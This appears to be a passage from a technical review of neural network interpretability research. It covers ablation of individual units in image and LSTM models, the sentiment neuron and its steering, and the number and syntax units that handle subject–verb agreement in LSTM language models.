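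This explanation doesn't fully account for the original result. When Morcos and colleagues looked at each layer separately, most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no correlation. Their convolutional networks also used batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activity during training. Amjad and colleagues found a weak link between selectivity and importance in networks that used batch normalization or sigmoid activation functions, the kind that LSTM gates use. Evidence from one type of image network may therefore not apply to another, let alone to LSTMs.

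Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, changed how selective the units became during training instead of removing them afterwards. They added a term to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha \times \text{average selectivity}$$

A negative α discourages selective units and a positive α encourages them. They trained 20 networks for each setting. Without the extra term, one type of network, trained on 200 classes of small photographs, had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. Reducing selectivity to 0.22 raised accuracy to 53.6%. Even at a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the term. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength they tried, to about 25% at the strongest setting.

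The penalty might only move the same information from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the most selective combinations. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers.

The experiment shows that image classification doesn't require very selective units. But an ordinary network, which hasn't learned to do without such units, may still depend on the ones it developed. Ablation has the opposite limitation, as Leavitt and Morcos point out, because it removes a unit from a network that learned to work with that unit present. The two methods test different things, so the result doesn't contradict the bed unit's effect on classifying youth hostels. Leavitt and Morcos also note that they tested only convolutional image classifiers.

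On balance, selective units in image networks seem to matter mainly for a few classes, and averaging over all classes hides this. If the same is true of LSTMs, the effect of a quotation cell is most likely to appear at the ends of quotations.

### Removing units from language networks

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) were early to apply ablation to language, in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They tested single units only in feed-forward networks that assign labels such as part of speech, not in recurrent networks. Each word enters such a network as a vector of 50 numbers. They set one coordinate to zero for every word and measured the relative change in loss.

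With one popular set of word vectors, coordinate 31, which was strongly correlated with word frequency, was by far the most important for nearly every task. When the researchers deleted it and retrained the network, coordinate 26, which also tracks word frequency, became dominant. When they deleted both and retrained, importance spread over most of the other coordinates and accuracy didn't fall. So the task didn't require coordinate 31, even though the original network depended heavily on it. Training with dropout also spread importance more evenly in most tasks, because the network couldn't rely on any one coordinate being present.

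Dropout makes ablation results harder to interpret in any network trained with it. Morcos and colleagues note that a network with spare capacity can become robust to dropout by copying information into several units. It needs only enough copies to withstand the loss of the fraction of units that dropout removes. A unit could then appear unimportant when ablated even if the network depends on the feature it carries.

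In their study of LSTMs, Li and colleagues erased words from the input. Removing a word such as "masterpiece" from a film review affected LSTMs much more than a simple recurrent network. Some of that difference may come from the measure, which divides the change in loss by the original loss. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as a rise from 1 to 2, so a network that gave the correct answer a probability near 1 can get a very high score.

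### Removing many units from LSTMs

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, removed units from LSTMs. They trained two-layer translation models between English and French and from German to English, as well as LSTM language models. For each language pair, they trained three models on different parts of the data. They ranked every unit in a model by its highest correlation with any unit in the other two. They hypothesized that separately trained networks would share the units that matter most.

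They measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Removing the top 50 units, or 2.5% of the total, lowered the score by 15 to 20 points, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by about 0.5. The language models' predictions also got much worse much sooner when the researchers removed units from the top of the ranking than from the bottom.

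Importance is thus very uneven in these LSTMs, and a unit's tendency to reappear in other networks helps predict it. However, comparing the top of the ranking with the bottom may overstate how well the ranking predicts importance, since many of the bottom units may be nearly inactive. Dalvi and colleagues also compared their ranking with rankings by variance and by distance from the mean. Those rankings shared fewer than 10% of their top 50 units with the original, and removing units in those orders did less damage.

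The top-ranked units included several that track a word's position in the sentence, and others that correspond to conjunctions, determiners or punctuation. So some of the most important units are readable. But the ranking doesn't measure readability, and the 15 to 20 points are the combined effect of all 50 units.

Dalvi and colleagues' second ranking is a closer test of whether units that track a nameable feature matter more. They trained probes to identify properties such as part of speech and ranked units by the size of their weights in the probe. Removing the top units in this ranking damaged translation less than removing the top units in the cross-model ranking, but more than removing the bottom units in the cross-model ranking. Units that help a probe identify parts of speech therefore matter for translation, though less than some other units.

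The researchers also used the probe ranking to study redundancy. They kept only the top or bottom units and set the rest to zero, first with the original probe and then with a new probe trained on the units they had kept. The results for English parts of speech in a translation model were:

| Units kept | Accuracy of original probe | Accuracy of retrained probe |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | – |
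| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |
| Top 20% | 84.1% | 91.2% |
| Bottom 20% | 21.5% | 87.2% |

The bottom tenth of units seems useless when tested with the original probe, but a new probe trained on those units scores 80.6%. Many units contain the information, and which ones seem to carry it depends on whether the probe is retrained. These results don't show which units matter to the translation model's own performance, because only the probes were restricted to the reduced set.

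The accuracies are high partly because the task is easy. Giving each known word its most common part of speech, and each unknown word the most common one overall, is right 91.6% of the time. The probe with all units is only about two points better, so much of the information it uses could be just which word is present.

Dalvi and colleagues counted how many units it took to make up a quarter of the probe's total weight for each property. Months of the year took only a couple of units, the end of a sentence took fewer than ten, and nouns, verbs and adjectives took several dozen. In general, small fixed classes of words were concentrated in fewer units than large open ones. The exact counts depend on the cut-off and on the penalty used to train the probe, which combined L1 and L2, but the difference between a couple of units and several dozen is large.

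Even the concentrated units weren't always clean. The ten words that most activated a "month" unit in an English–French model were nine month names and "presidential". A "negation" unit responded to "no", "not" and "neither", but also to "appeal".

Information also seemed more concentrated in the language models than in the translation models. Probes retrained on the top tenth of units beat those retrained on the bottom tenth by an average of 25.5 percentage points in the language models and 12.8 in the translation models. Dalvi and colleagues caution that the architecture might explain the difference, since the translation models read each sentence in both directions and the language models in only one.

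Bau and colleagues removed units from the 500-unit top encoder layer of their translation models. They ranked the units in several ways, including by each unit's highest correlation with a unit in another model and by how well all the units of another model together could predict it. In an English–Spanish model, removing the top 50 units under either of these rankings lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 or 3.

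They also ranked directions, which are weighted combinations of units, by how strongly they corresponded to directions in other models. Removing five directions lowered the BLEU score by 15 points, about as much as removing 50 single units. This suggests that much of the information the decoder relies on is spread across units. The comparison isn't quite even, because a direction can draw on all 500 units and may account for far more of the layer's activity than a typical unit does. Removing five random directions with similar variance would have been a useful control.

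The rankings based on matching single units tended to pick out units that track position in the sentence, while those based on many units at once tended to pick out information about the current word. Bau and colleagues concluded that a few units can represent position, because it is a simple quantity, but that the identity of a word is often spread over many.

Parenthesis detection was also fairly concentrated in a few units. In one English–Spanish model, the best unit had an F1 score of 0.72 and the second-best only 0.26. In 13 of the 15 translation models, the best parenthesis unit was among the top 50 in the ranking by highest correlation. Removing the top 50 would therefore usually remove it, but wouldn't show how much of the damage came from losing that unit. Testing this would require removing the parenthesis unit alone and checking whether the translations lose their closing parentheses.

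Morcos and colleagues compared the selectivity of units in image networks with their importance. The LSTM studies don't compare how clean every unit is with how important it is, but they show that a small share of units accounts for a large share of performance and that some of those units have a recognisable function. Researchers have also tested a few famous units individually, including units that track grammatical number and the sentiment neuron. Leavitt and Morcos describe the effects of removing the sentiment neuron as equivocal.

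However, important units needn't have a recognisable function. In *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, Chien, Zhang and Honey chose units by their timescales and connections, without asking what they represented. They studied a word-level LSTM with two layers of 650 units and identified two small groups in the upper layer, nine "controller" units and ten "integrator" units. The controller units had unusually strong connections to one another and to the gates of other units. The integrator units retained context for a long time, but their outgoing connections were close to the network's average pattern.

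The researchers expected the integrators to matter most late in a sentence, when there is more context to hold. They removed each group and compared the effect with removing the same number of random units from the same layer. Removing the controllers lowered the probability of the correct next word in general, while removing the integrators lowered it only for the last words of sentences. The result for the integrators is fairly persuasive because it matches the researchers' prediction.

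Chien and colleagues call the ablation preliminary, and they ran it in only one network. They found no integrators in a character-level LSTM, and neither a smaller word-level LSTM nor a gated recurrent network showed the same link between timescale and connections. The random units also weren't matched for connection strength. That may matter for the controllers, since Zhou and colleagues found in image networks that the total size of a unit's weights predicted its effect on overall accuracy, while selectivity didn't. Almost all of the long-timescale units in the word-level LSTM have no known function, so it can be easier to establish that a unit matters to the network than to establish what it represents.

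## The sentiment neuron

The sentiment neuron has a fairly clear meaning, unlike the units that Chien and colleagues removed, but researchers disagree about how much depends on it.

Radford and colleagues found the sentiment neuron in a multiplicative LSTM, a variant in which the current character changes the weights that carry the hidden state to the next step. They chose this design because it learned faster than an ordinary LSTM in early runs. They trained the model for one pass over the 82 million Amazon reviews, which took about a month on four graphics processors.

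To classify reviews, they let the model read each one to the end, took tanh of each cell's final stored value and trained a linear probe on these 4,096 numbers. The probe scored 91.8% on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of single sentences from film reviews, above the previous record of 90.2%. According to OpenAI, 232 labelled sentences were enough to match the previous record, which had used 6,920.

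### Why the L1 penalty singled out one unit

Radford and colleagues used an L1 penalty because it worked better than L2 when labels were scarce. L1 pushes most weights to exactly zero because it penalizes small weights more heavily than L2 does. If λ is the strength of the penalty, raising a weight from 0 to 0.01 increases the L1 penalty by 0.01λ, so a weight stays at zero unless changing it lowers the loss by more than λ times the size of the change. The same change increases the L2 penalty by only 0.0001λ, so almost any unit that helps at all gets some weight.

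Suppose unit S is +1 or −1 and has the right sign for 92.5% of reviews. Unit T copies S but makes mistakes on another 5% of reviews, so it is right for 87.5%. If half the reviews are positive, the correlations with the label are 0.85 for S and 0.75 for T, and the two units have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. For a linear model with half the mean squared error as its loss and λ = 0.1, the best weights are:

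| Penalty | Weight of S | Weight of T |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| L2 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| L1, with S removed | – | 0.65 |

The zero in the first row means that T adds too little to S to justify including it. T still carries sentiment information, as the last row shows.

Although the penalty can hide other units in this way, it can't make a poor unit accurate. Radford and colleagues tested the sentiment neuron separately by fitting a threshold to its value alone. This classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a probe on all 4,096 units. They inferred that a single number represents "almost all information the model retains that is relevant to sentiment analysis". OpenAI likewise claimed in its announcement that the neuron contains "almost all of the sentiment signal".

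### Removing the neuron from the classifier

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this inference with the weights OpenAI released. They trained one probe on all units, one on all units except the sentiment neuron and one on the neuron alone. Besides SST and IMDB, they used short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes (MR) and customer product reviews (CR).

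| Units given to the probe | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| The neuron alone | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Removing the neuron never lowered accuracy by as much as one percentage point. On SST, accuracy rose by 0.11 points, and Donnelly and Roegiest suggest that the neuron hinders the probe there. But that rise amounts to about two test sentences, so chance could easily explain it.

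The same goes for their search for other units that lower the probe's accuracy. They removed each unit in turn and retrained the probe. The best of these 4,096 attempts reached 92.15%, a gain of roughly seven correctly classified sentences. Removing several of the supposedly harmful units together brought no substantial improvement, as one would expect if the individual gains were luck.

The neuron alone did better on IMDB than on the other datasets, and IMDB is the one for which Radford and colleagues reported its accuracy. Using the neuron instead of all units raised the number of errors by about 11% on IMDB but 39% on SST. IMDB reviews are about ten times as long as the texts in the other datasets, and reviewers often repeat their verdict, so a somewhat noisy unit has more chances to detect it.

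Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 probes on SST, each using 100 randomly chosen units. Most of the probes scored higher than the neuron alone, whose score fell in the lower tail of the distribution. Only about 24 of the 1,000 sets would have included the neuron, so it can't explain why most of the probes did better.

Many units that are each barely better than chance can together produce this result. Suppose each of 100 units is slightly higher on average for positive reviews, has independent, bell-shaped noise, and classifies 55% of reviews correctly. Adding the units multiplies the signal by 100 but the noise by only 10, so the sum classifies about 89.6% correctly, slightly more than the neuron's 88.5%. Real units share some of their noise, so 100 of them would each have to classify more than 55% correctly to do as well.

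Outperforming one unit with 100 is easy, but a probe on 100 units has to learn 100 weights. A probe that relies on one strong unit has to learn little more than the unit's sign and a threshold. This probably helps explain why Radford and colleagues needed so few labels. The 2019 experiments do not undermine that advantage.

The neuron has appeared in more than one training run. When Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the model, they again found a strongly predictive unit, but with the opposite sign, and they report that NVIDIA had found the same in its own reproduction. The sign is arbitrary, because reversing the sign of a cell's stored value and of every weight that reads from it leaves the network's predictions unchanged.

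Even if two out of two training runs produced the neuron, we could say with 95% confidence only that more than 22% of such runs produce it. In *Large Scale Language Modeling*, Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018) cut the training time for a model of this size to four hours on 128 processors. At that speed, 20 runs would take a little over three days.

### Where the 2017 inference fails

The neuron nearly suffices for classifying reviews, and so do the other 4,095 units without it. It is therefore not necessary for the task. The IMDB results allow a rough estimate of the overlap. If half the reviews are positive and the errors are balanced, a classifier with accuracy a provides

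$$1 + a \log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

bits of information about the label. This comes to 0.61 bits for all units, 0.59 without the neuron and 0.58 for the neuron alone. The last two add up to 1.17 bits, but a positive-or-negative label contains only one bit. The neuron and the other units must therefore hold some of the same information, and probably most of it.

The 0.58-point gap that Radford and colleagues measured shows how little the other units add once the neuron's value is known. It supports the claim that the neuron contains nearly all the sentiment information that a linear probe can find, but it doesn't show that the other units contain little of that information. Radford and colleagues would have had to test the other units without the neuron to find that out.

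Donnelly and Roegiest make the opposite mistake when they conclude that the neuron doesn't contain "all or most" of the knowledge needed to detect sentiment. The good accuracy of other units shows that they contain this knowledge too, but it doesn't show that the neuron contains little of it. Even on SST, the neuron alone achieved 92% of the full set's above-chance accuracy.

### What the language model itself relies on

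Neither study measured how much the language model depends on the neuron. Donnelly and Roegiest let the model read the review with the neuron working normally, then removed the neuron's value from the probe's input. During the reading, the neuron could affect the gates of other units at every character, so some of those units might track sentiment only because of the neuron.

The probe also reads stored values, so a cell whose output gate is mostly closed could help the probe but have little effect on the model's prediction of the next character.

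A direct test would be to clamp the neuron at its mean while the model reads and measure the next-character loss. The effect should be largest where the next word depends on the reviewer's opinion, such as after "I would", which might continue with "recommend" or "return". With the neuron still clamped, researchers could then retrain the sentiment probe on the other units. If its accuracy fell by much more than the 0.51 points in the 2019 IMDB test, the other units must have been getting sentiment from the neuron. No published study appears to have done this, although the weights are public.

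Radford and colleagues suggest that the model learned sentiment because knowing the sentiment of a review helps predict its text. Their samples show that the neuron can influence what the model writes.

### Steering with the neuron

To produce those samples, Radford and colleagues fixed the neuron at +1 or −1 for every character the model generated. At +1, the printed reviews are nearly all praise. At −1, most are complaints, but some include remarks such as "Great little item." Radford and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the training data, which contained more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones. They drew the samples at random but did not report how often fixing the neuron produced the intended sentiment. OpenAI nevertheless called the neuron "a direct dial" for sentiment.

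Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019, *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*) had a multiplicative LSTM of the same size continue 1,000 real reviews, 20 times each, and used a separate classifier to check whether the new text had the same sentiment as the original. For Amazon reviews, fixing the neuron raised the share of continuations with matching sentiment from 63.2% to 70.7%. For Yelp reviews, the share was 71.0% without fixing the neuron and 70.1% with it fixed, a difference well within the margin of error.

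This comparison may understate the neuron's influence, because even the unsteered model had just read a review with the desired sentiment. But with the neuron set to an extreme value, about three in ten generated reviews still had the wrong sentiment. The classifier's error rate was only about 4%, so its mistakes can't explain most of these failures. The neuron seems to be one of several influences on sentiment.

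Successful steering doesn't show that the network depends on the neuron, just as it didn't for the tense units in Bau and colleagues' translation models. To show that the neuron is special, researchers would have to fix other units in the same way and find that they have less effect. Neither study of the neuron reports that control.

Such controls can change the conclusion. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) steered two small transformers along a direction that separates positive from negative emotions. The models' preference for the answer "positive" over "negative" shifted as expected, but in every case at least one of 50 random directions shifted it more. The emotion direction had a larger effect than every random one only after the researchers removed a component common to neutral text.

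Steering and ablation can also give different results for the same model family. In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, a single-author preprint, Radwan (2026) found that removing a positive–negative direction lowered sentiment accuracy by 5.5 points in a Llama model and by 37.2 points in a Qwen model. Yet adding the direction steered Llama models' text and had no detectable effect on Qwen models. The accuracies come from a probe trained on the intact model, not from the models' own answers, so part of the 37.2-point drop may only show that the probe lost the input it had learned to use.

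### Sentiment as a direction

A single unit is a direction that runs along one coordinate. If sentiment instead lies along a direction that involves many coordinates, a hundred random units could recover it fairly well, as they did in the 2019 experiment.

Some recurrent networks represent sentiment as a position along a line. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* describes LSTMs and other recurrent networks trained directly to classify reviews. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the hidden state. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state towards one end of a line and words such as "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words hardly moved it.

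Between such words the state barely moved, so its position on the line worked as a running total. The total faded over roughly 1,000 words, much longer than the average review of about 175 words. But these networks learned sentiment from labels, so a network that learned only to predict characters may store it differently.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, found a sentiment direction in the residual stream of several families of transformers. The residual stream is a vector at each position in the text, to which every layer adds its output. Several ways of finding the direction, including clustering the vectors for 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives, gave similar results. The 2023 version of the paper, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, reports that the direction was spread over many coordinates,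 as expected, because the architecture doesn't single out any coordinate of the residual stream.

A direction can be spread over the residual stream even if only a few neurons in each layer contribute much to it. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) reports that switching off the two to four neurons in each layer most closely linked to an emotion caused most of the fall in the model's position along that emotion's direction. Switching off up to 128 added little. This result is about the emotion's representation and doesn't show how much the model's behaviour changed.

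Tigges and colleagues tested whether the sentiment direction affects a model's behaviour. They gave Pythia-2.8b, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, film reviews followed by the words "Review Sentiment:" and checked whether it gave "Positive" or "Negative" the higher probability. Then they replaced the component of the model's activations along the sentiment direction with an average value, for every word and in every layer. Accuracy started at 100% because they used only reviews that the model had classified correctly. It fell to 62% on SST and 57% on IMDB, where guessing would score 50%. Removing random directions changed SST accuracy by less than one percentage point.

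Removing the sentiment direction from the running model cost it about three quarters of its above-chance accuracy on SST. Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%, so the model also stores sentiment at positions that express no sentiment themselves. The sentiment neuron has not yet been tested this way, by changing the running model and scoring the model's own answers.

Random directions are a weak control, however, because removing one usually changes the network's activity very little. Khan and colleagues removed a set of emotion directions from their two models, and accuracy on tweets fell by 9.3 and 9.7 points, compared with less than one point for random sets of the same size. But removing the emotion directions also changed the activity at least six times as much. When they scaled the removal down to match the random sets' effect on activity, accuracy fell only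 2.4 and 1.1 points more than with random removal. On SST, the extra drop was about 0.6 points in both models and wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Tigges and colleagues describe no such matching, so the size of the disturbance may account for part of the 38-point drop in Pythia.

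## The number units of an LSTM language model

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested every unit of an LSTM language model to find those whose removal damaged its handling of grammatical number. Only then did they examine what those units did. The sentiment neuron has not yet been tested this directly.

### Agreement across another noun

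A present-tense English verb agrees in number with its subject, as in "the boy greets" and "the boys greet". In "the boys near the car greet the guy", "car" is an attractor, a noun that stands between the subject and the verb and differs in number from the subject. Linzen and Baroni (2020) point out in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* that in most English sentences the subject is the last noun before the verb. A network that always copied the number of the last noun would therefore do well on ordinary text but fail when that noun is an attractor.

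Kristina Gulordava and colleagues had trained the LSTM to predict the next word of Wikipedia text, with no special training in agreement. It has two layers of 650 units. Lakretz and colleagues gave it the beginning of a sentence and counted its answer as correct if it gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. They built the sentences from short word lists, 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns.

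They then fixed each of the 1,300 units at zero, one at a time, and repeated the tests. Two units in the second layer, 776 and 988, stood out. A dash in the table marks a loss of less than 10 points.

| Example | Intact network | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys greet | 100% | – | – |
| the boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3% | 79.2% | – |
| the boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7% | – | 82.0% |
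| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| the boy near the car greets | 99.2% | – | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |

Removing unit 776 lowered accuracy only on sentences with plural subjects, and removing unit 988 lowered it only on those with singular subjects. No other unit's removal repeatedly brought accuracy down to about 50% when the attractor differed from the subject in number. A 44-point loss over 600 sentences is also far too large to be due to chance, even as the largest of 1,300 results.

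Without unit 776, accuracy fell by 20 points even on sentences like "The boys openly and deliberately greet", which have no attractor noun. The rest of the network evidently begins to lose the subject's number after as few as three words.

The damaged network's accuracy was near 50% on sentences with a conflicting attractor, but this doesn't mean that it was guessing. If it had only followed the nearest noun, it would have got nearly all of these sentences wrong, so something else must still have favoured the right verb in about half of them.

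The results also depended on the test sentences. On a set of natural sentences, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing unit 988 lowered it by less than 10 points. Someone who had used only natural sentences might have missed unit 988, the singular unit.

### How a number unit stores its value

A number unit has a harder task than a quotation cell, because it has to store the number of one noun and ignore the number of the next. Lakretz and colleagues worked out how an ideal singular unit would do this and compared it with the real ones. For "the boy near the cars greets", the ideal unit works as follows:

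- At "boy", the forget gate falls to 0 and clears the old value. The input gate opens and lets in a value that stands for "singular".
- At "near" and "the", the input gate is shut and the forget gate is at 1, so the value stays as it is.
- At "cars", the input gate stays shut and keeps the plural out. The output gate opens, because the verb comes next and the stored value now has to reach the output layer.

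If the subject is plural, the singular unit's input gate stays shut at the subject too, and the cell stores nothing.

Both real units follow this sequence, each for its own number, except that the input gate doesn't close completely at the word after the subject. The researchers speculate that this helps with compound nouns. In "the school buses", for example, the second noun carries the number, so a unit that closed its input gate right after "school" would store the wrong number.

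The partly open gate may also explain why the value stored for a singular subject is below −1 by the time the verb is due. A single write can't take an empty cell that far, because the input gate and the candidate value are both smaller than 1 in magnitude. The cell must have added to its value at more than one word.

The negative sign is arbitrary, but the unit's output weights have to match it. Suppose unit 988 has a visible value of −0.8, with a weight of −0.5 to "greets" and +0.5 to "greet". It then adds 0.4 to the score of "greets" and subtracts 0.4 from the score of "greet", which multiplies the odds of "greets" over "greet" by e^0.8, or about 2.2. The real weights of both number units separate singular from plural verbs in this way, while those of two arbitrarily chosen units don't.

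*What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?* (Lakretz, Dehaene and King, 2020) describes the plural unit as silent, or around zero, when the subject is singular. Zero was therefore a sensible value for the ablations, though it would not be for a quotation cell that is always near −1 or +1. Setting a number unit to zero puts it in the state it would normally be in for a subject of the other number, which explains why each ablation damaged only one kind of sentence.

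The two units also inhibit each other. When one is active, its connections push the other's input and forget gates towards 0, so the other unit is less likely to store a new value or keep an old one.

### The syntax units

These gates need a signal that a subject has appeared but its verb hasn't. The word "cars" can't set them by itself, because it should open the plural unit's input gate when it is the subject and leave it shut when it is an attractor.

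To find such a signal, the researchers trained a linear probe on the hidden state to predict how many levels of the sentence's structure are open at each word. In "ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", six levels are open at "teachers" but only two at "are". Depth tends to grow with a word's position, so they sampled 4,033 words in a way that removed this correlation. The probe explained 85% of the variance in depth. A small group of units had unusually large weights in the probe, and the researchers called them syntax units.

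One of them, unit 1150, is easy to interpret. Its stored value stays positive from the subject to the main verb, even if another verb comes in between, and then drops abruptly. Its connections to the number units, 776 and 988, are also extreme. Compared with the weights from other units, its weights to their forget gates are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above average, and its weights to their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 below. While unit 1150 is positive, it pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, which preserves the stored number. When it turns negative, it does the opposite, so the number units can store a new value.

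This account of the wiring is convincing, but the researchers don't report clamping unit 1150 to see whether the number units' gates then fail. They did remove 1,300 units one at a time, including 1150, but removing it didn't repeatedly bring accuracy down to chance the way removing 776 or 988 did, so other units probably help control the gates.

The remaining syntax units had no easily interpretable pattern and no clear connections to the number units. Removing all the syntax units together reduced accuracy on natural sentences and on most types of sentence with a conflicting attractor significantly more than removing random sets of the same size did. The result was borderline (p = 0.052) for sentences like "the boys near the car greet". Because the group included unit 1150, the experiment doesn't show how much the hard-to-interpret units contributed. Removing every unit in the group except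 1150 would have shown this.

### Number in the other units

No single-unit ablation disrupted number agreement in simple sentences such as "the boys greet", so the network must also represent number elsewhere. Lakretz and colleagues trained a probe to read the subject's number from the network's activity at the subject, leaving out units 776 and 988. They then applied the probe to later words, using only sentences whose two nouns differed in number.

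The probe worked fairly well up to the word before the attractor. At the attractor, its AUC fell to about 0. An uninformative probe would score 0.5, so a score near 0 means that the probe was consistently predicting the attractor's number instead of the subject's. So the other units seem to encode the number of the latest noun, whatever its role in the sentence. Units 776 and 988 indicated the subject's number throughout.

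The researchers identified ten of these short-range units in the second layer. Each one distinguished singular from plural subjects with an AUC above 0.9 when the subject appeared, then switched at the next noun if that noun differed in number. Removing all ten reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing ten random units did, based on 1,000 random sets. The paper doesn't report the size of the drop, and the random sets are a weak comparison because the researchers had picked the ten partly for their connections to verbs.

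The network therefore encodes the same feature in two ways, with a local code that works over long distances and a distributed code that works over short ones. The two codes can conflict. When the network chose the wrong verb, the long-range units almost always still held the right number. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the short-range units may have outweighed them, but report this only as an informal observation.

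Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, had already found signs of two codes in the same network. They trained a separate probe for each position in the sentence. A probe trained at the subject worked poorly at later words, while probes trained on the words between subject and verb worked well at one another's positions. But each probe took a whole layer as input, so the results couldn't show that two units carried most of the number information over long distances.

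Giulianelli and colleagues also adjusted the network's activity just after the subject so that the probes' predictions moved towards the correct number. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on natural sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense versions of them. The test set was small, so these gains correspond to three more correct answers out of 41 and 18 more out of 369. The adjustment used the correct answer, so it wasn't a way to make the network better at grammar, but the gains suggest that the network uses the information the probes detect.

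They explain the network's errors differently. In sentences the network got wrong, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any attractor had appeared. This is hard to reconcile with long-range units that are almost always right, although the two studies used different sentences.

### What a search by effect can find

Someone selecting units by their activations alone could easily have chosen the wrong ones. At least ten short-range units respond clearly to singular and plural nouns, but no single one of them is necessary to the network. Ablation identified the two units that long-distance agreement depends on.

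Removing units one at a time would have missed the short-range units, because the remaining ones compensate for the loss of any single unit. The researchers found the short-range units by decoding grammatical number from the units' activity and examining their output weights.

The ablation also doesn't show that units 776 and 988 respond only to number. The plots of their activity come from sentences built on a few templates. Unit 776 might also respond to something unrelated to number in ordinary Wikipedia text, and removing it would still impair agreement just as much.

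### Twenty Italian networks

A footnote in the 2019 paper states that the key findings recurred in networks with other random seeds and settings, but it gives no figures. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) supplied figures for Italian in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*. They took an existing Italian LSTM of the same size and trained 19 more that differed from it only in their random seeds.

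The researchers found long-range units with the same gate sequence as in English in 19 of the 20 networks, though they seem to have judged the patterns by eye. Seven of those 19 networks used one unit for both singular and plural, with a positive value for one and a negative value for the other. From this count, we can be 95% confident that at least 78% of networks trained by this recipe would have such a long-range unit. No comparable count exists for the quotation cell or the sentiment neuron.

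The Italian networks depended less on any single unit. In the original network, removing the most important unit, 815, lowered accuracy from 94% to 75% for plural subjects with a singular attractor, but only from 98% to 95% for singular subjects with a plural attractor. Removing one unit never reduced accuracy to chance in any of the 20 networks.

Lakretz and colleagues therefore ranked the units by how much removing each one alone reduced accuracy, then removed them cumulatively. For plural subjects with a singular attractor, average accuracy fell to chance after two removals and eventually to around 10%. At that point the networks chose the singular verb nearly every time. Singular seems to be the default in these networks, and the long-range units mainly signal a plural.

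Not all of the damaging units were readable. In the original network, the second unit on the list held the subject's number less reliably than unit 815, and the third showed no clear long-range pattern.

The researchers found the same concentration for gender, which Italian adjectives share with the nouns they describe. Removing three units lowered average accuracy on sentences with a conflicting attractor to between 52% and 56%, and neither gender was a clear default. They also found ten short-range number units in the original Italian network. They didn't look for syntax units there because they lacked suitable resources, so the detailed evidence for a unit like 1150 comes only from the English network.

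Later work has found related patterns in other language models. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) identifies one neuron for singular determiners and one for plural determiners. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, report an asymmetry like the Italian one in three transformers. When they removed features that mark a noun as plural, the models switched to singular verbs, but the singular features had less influence. The researchers found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activity as a short list of features. Each feature is a direction in that activity rather than a single neuron.

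### Two subjects at once

If one or two units do nearly all the long-distance storage, the network should have trouble storing two numbers at once. Linzen and Baroni give the example "The kid that the parents of our neighbour like is tall." Just before "like", the long-range units should still hold the singular of "kid", because its verb hasn't come yet. The short-range units will have switched to the singular of "neighbour". Both therefore favour the incorrect "likes". The outer verb, "is", should be easier, although it is further from its subject.

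Lakretz and colleagues tested this prediction on the Italian network. They first used sentences in which the first subject's verb comes before the second subject, such as "the son says that the friend next to the boy knows". Unit 815 returned to its baseline after "says" and then stored the number of "friend", and the network made almost no errors.

In nested sentences, unit 815 held the outer subject's number until the outer verb, where the network did better than chance. On the inner verb, the network did worse than chance when the two subjects differed in number and another noun came between the inner subject and its verb. Without that noun, it still made many errors but did better than chance, which fits the idea that short-range units can handle the inner verb when it directly follows its subject.

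The below-chance result supports the proposed mechanism, because a network that had only lost the inner subject's number should be right about half the time. The extra noun may have caused some of the errors. But the error rate also depended on whether the outer subject differed in number from the inner one, as expected if the long-range unit was supplying the wrong number.

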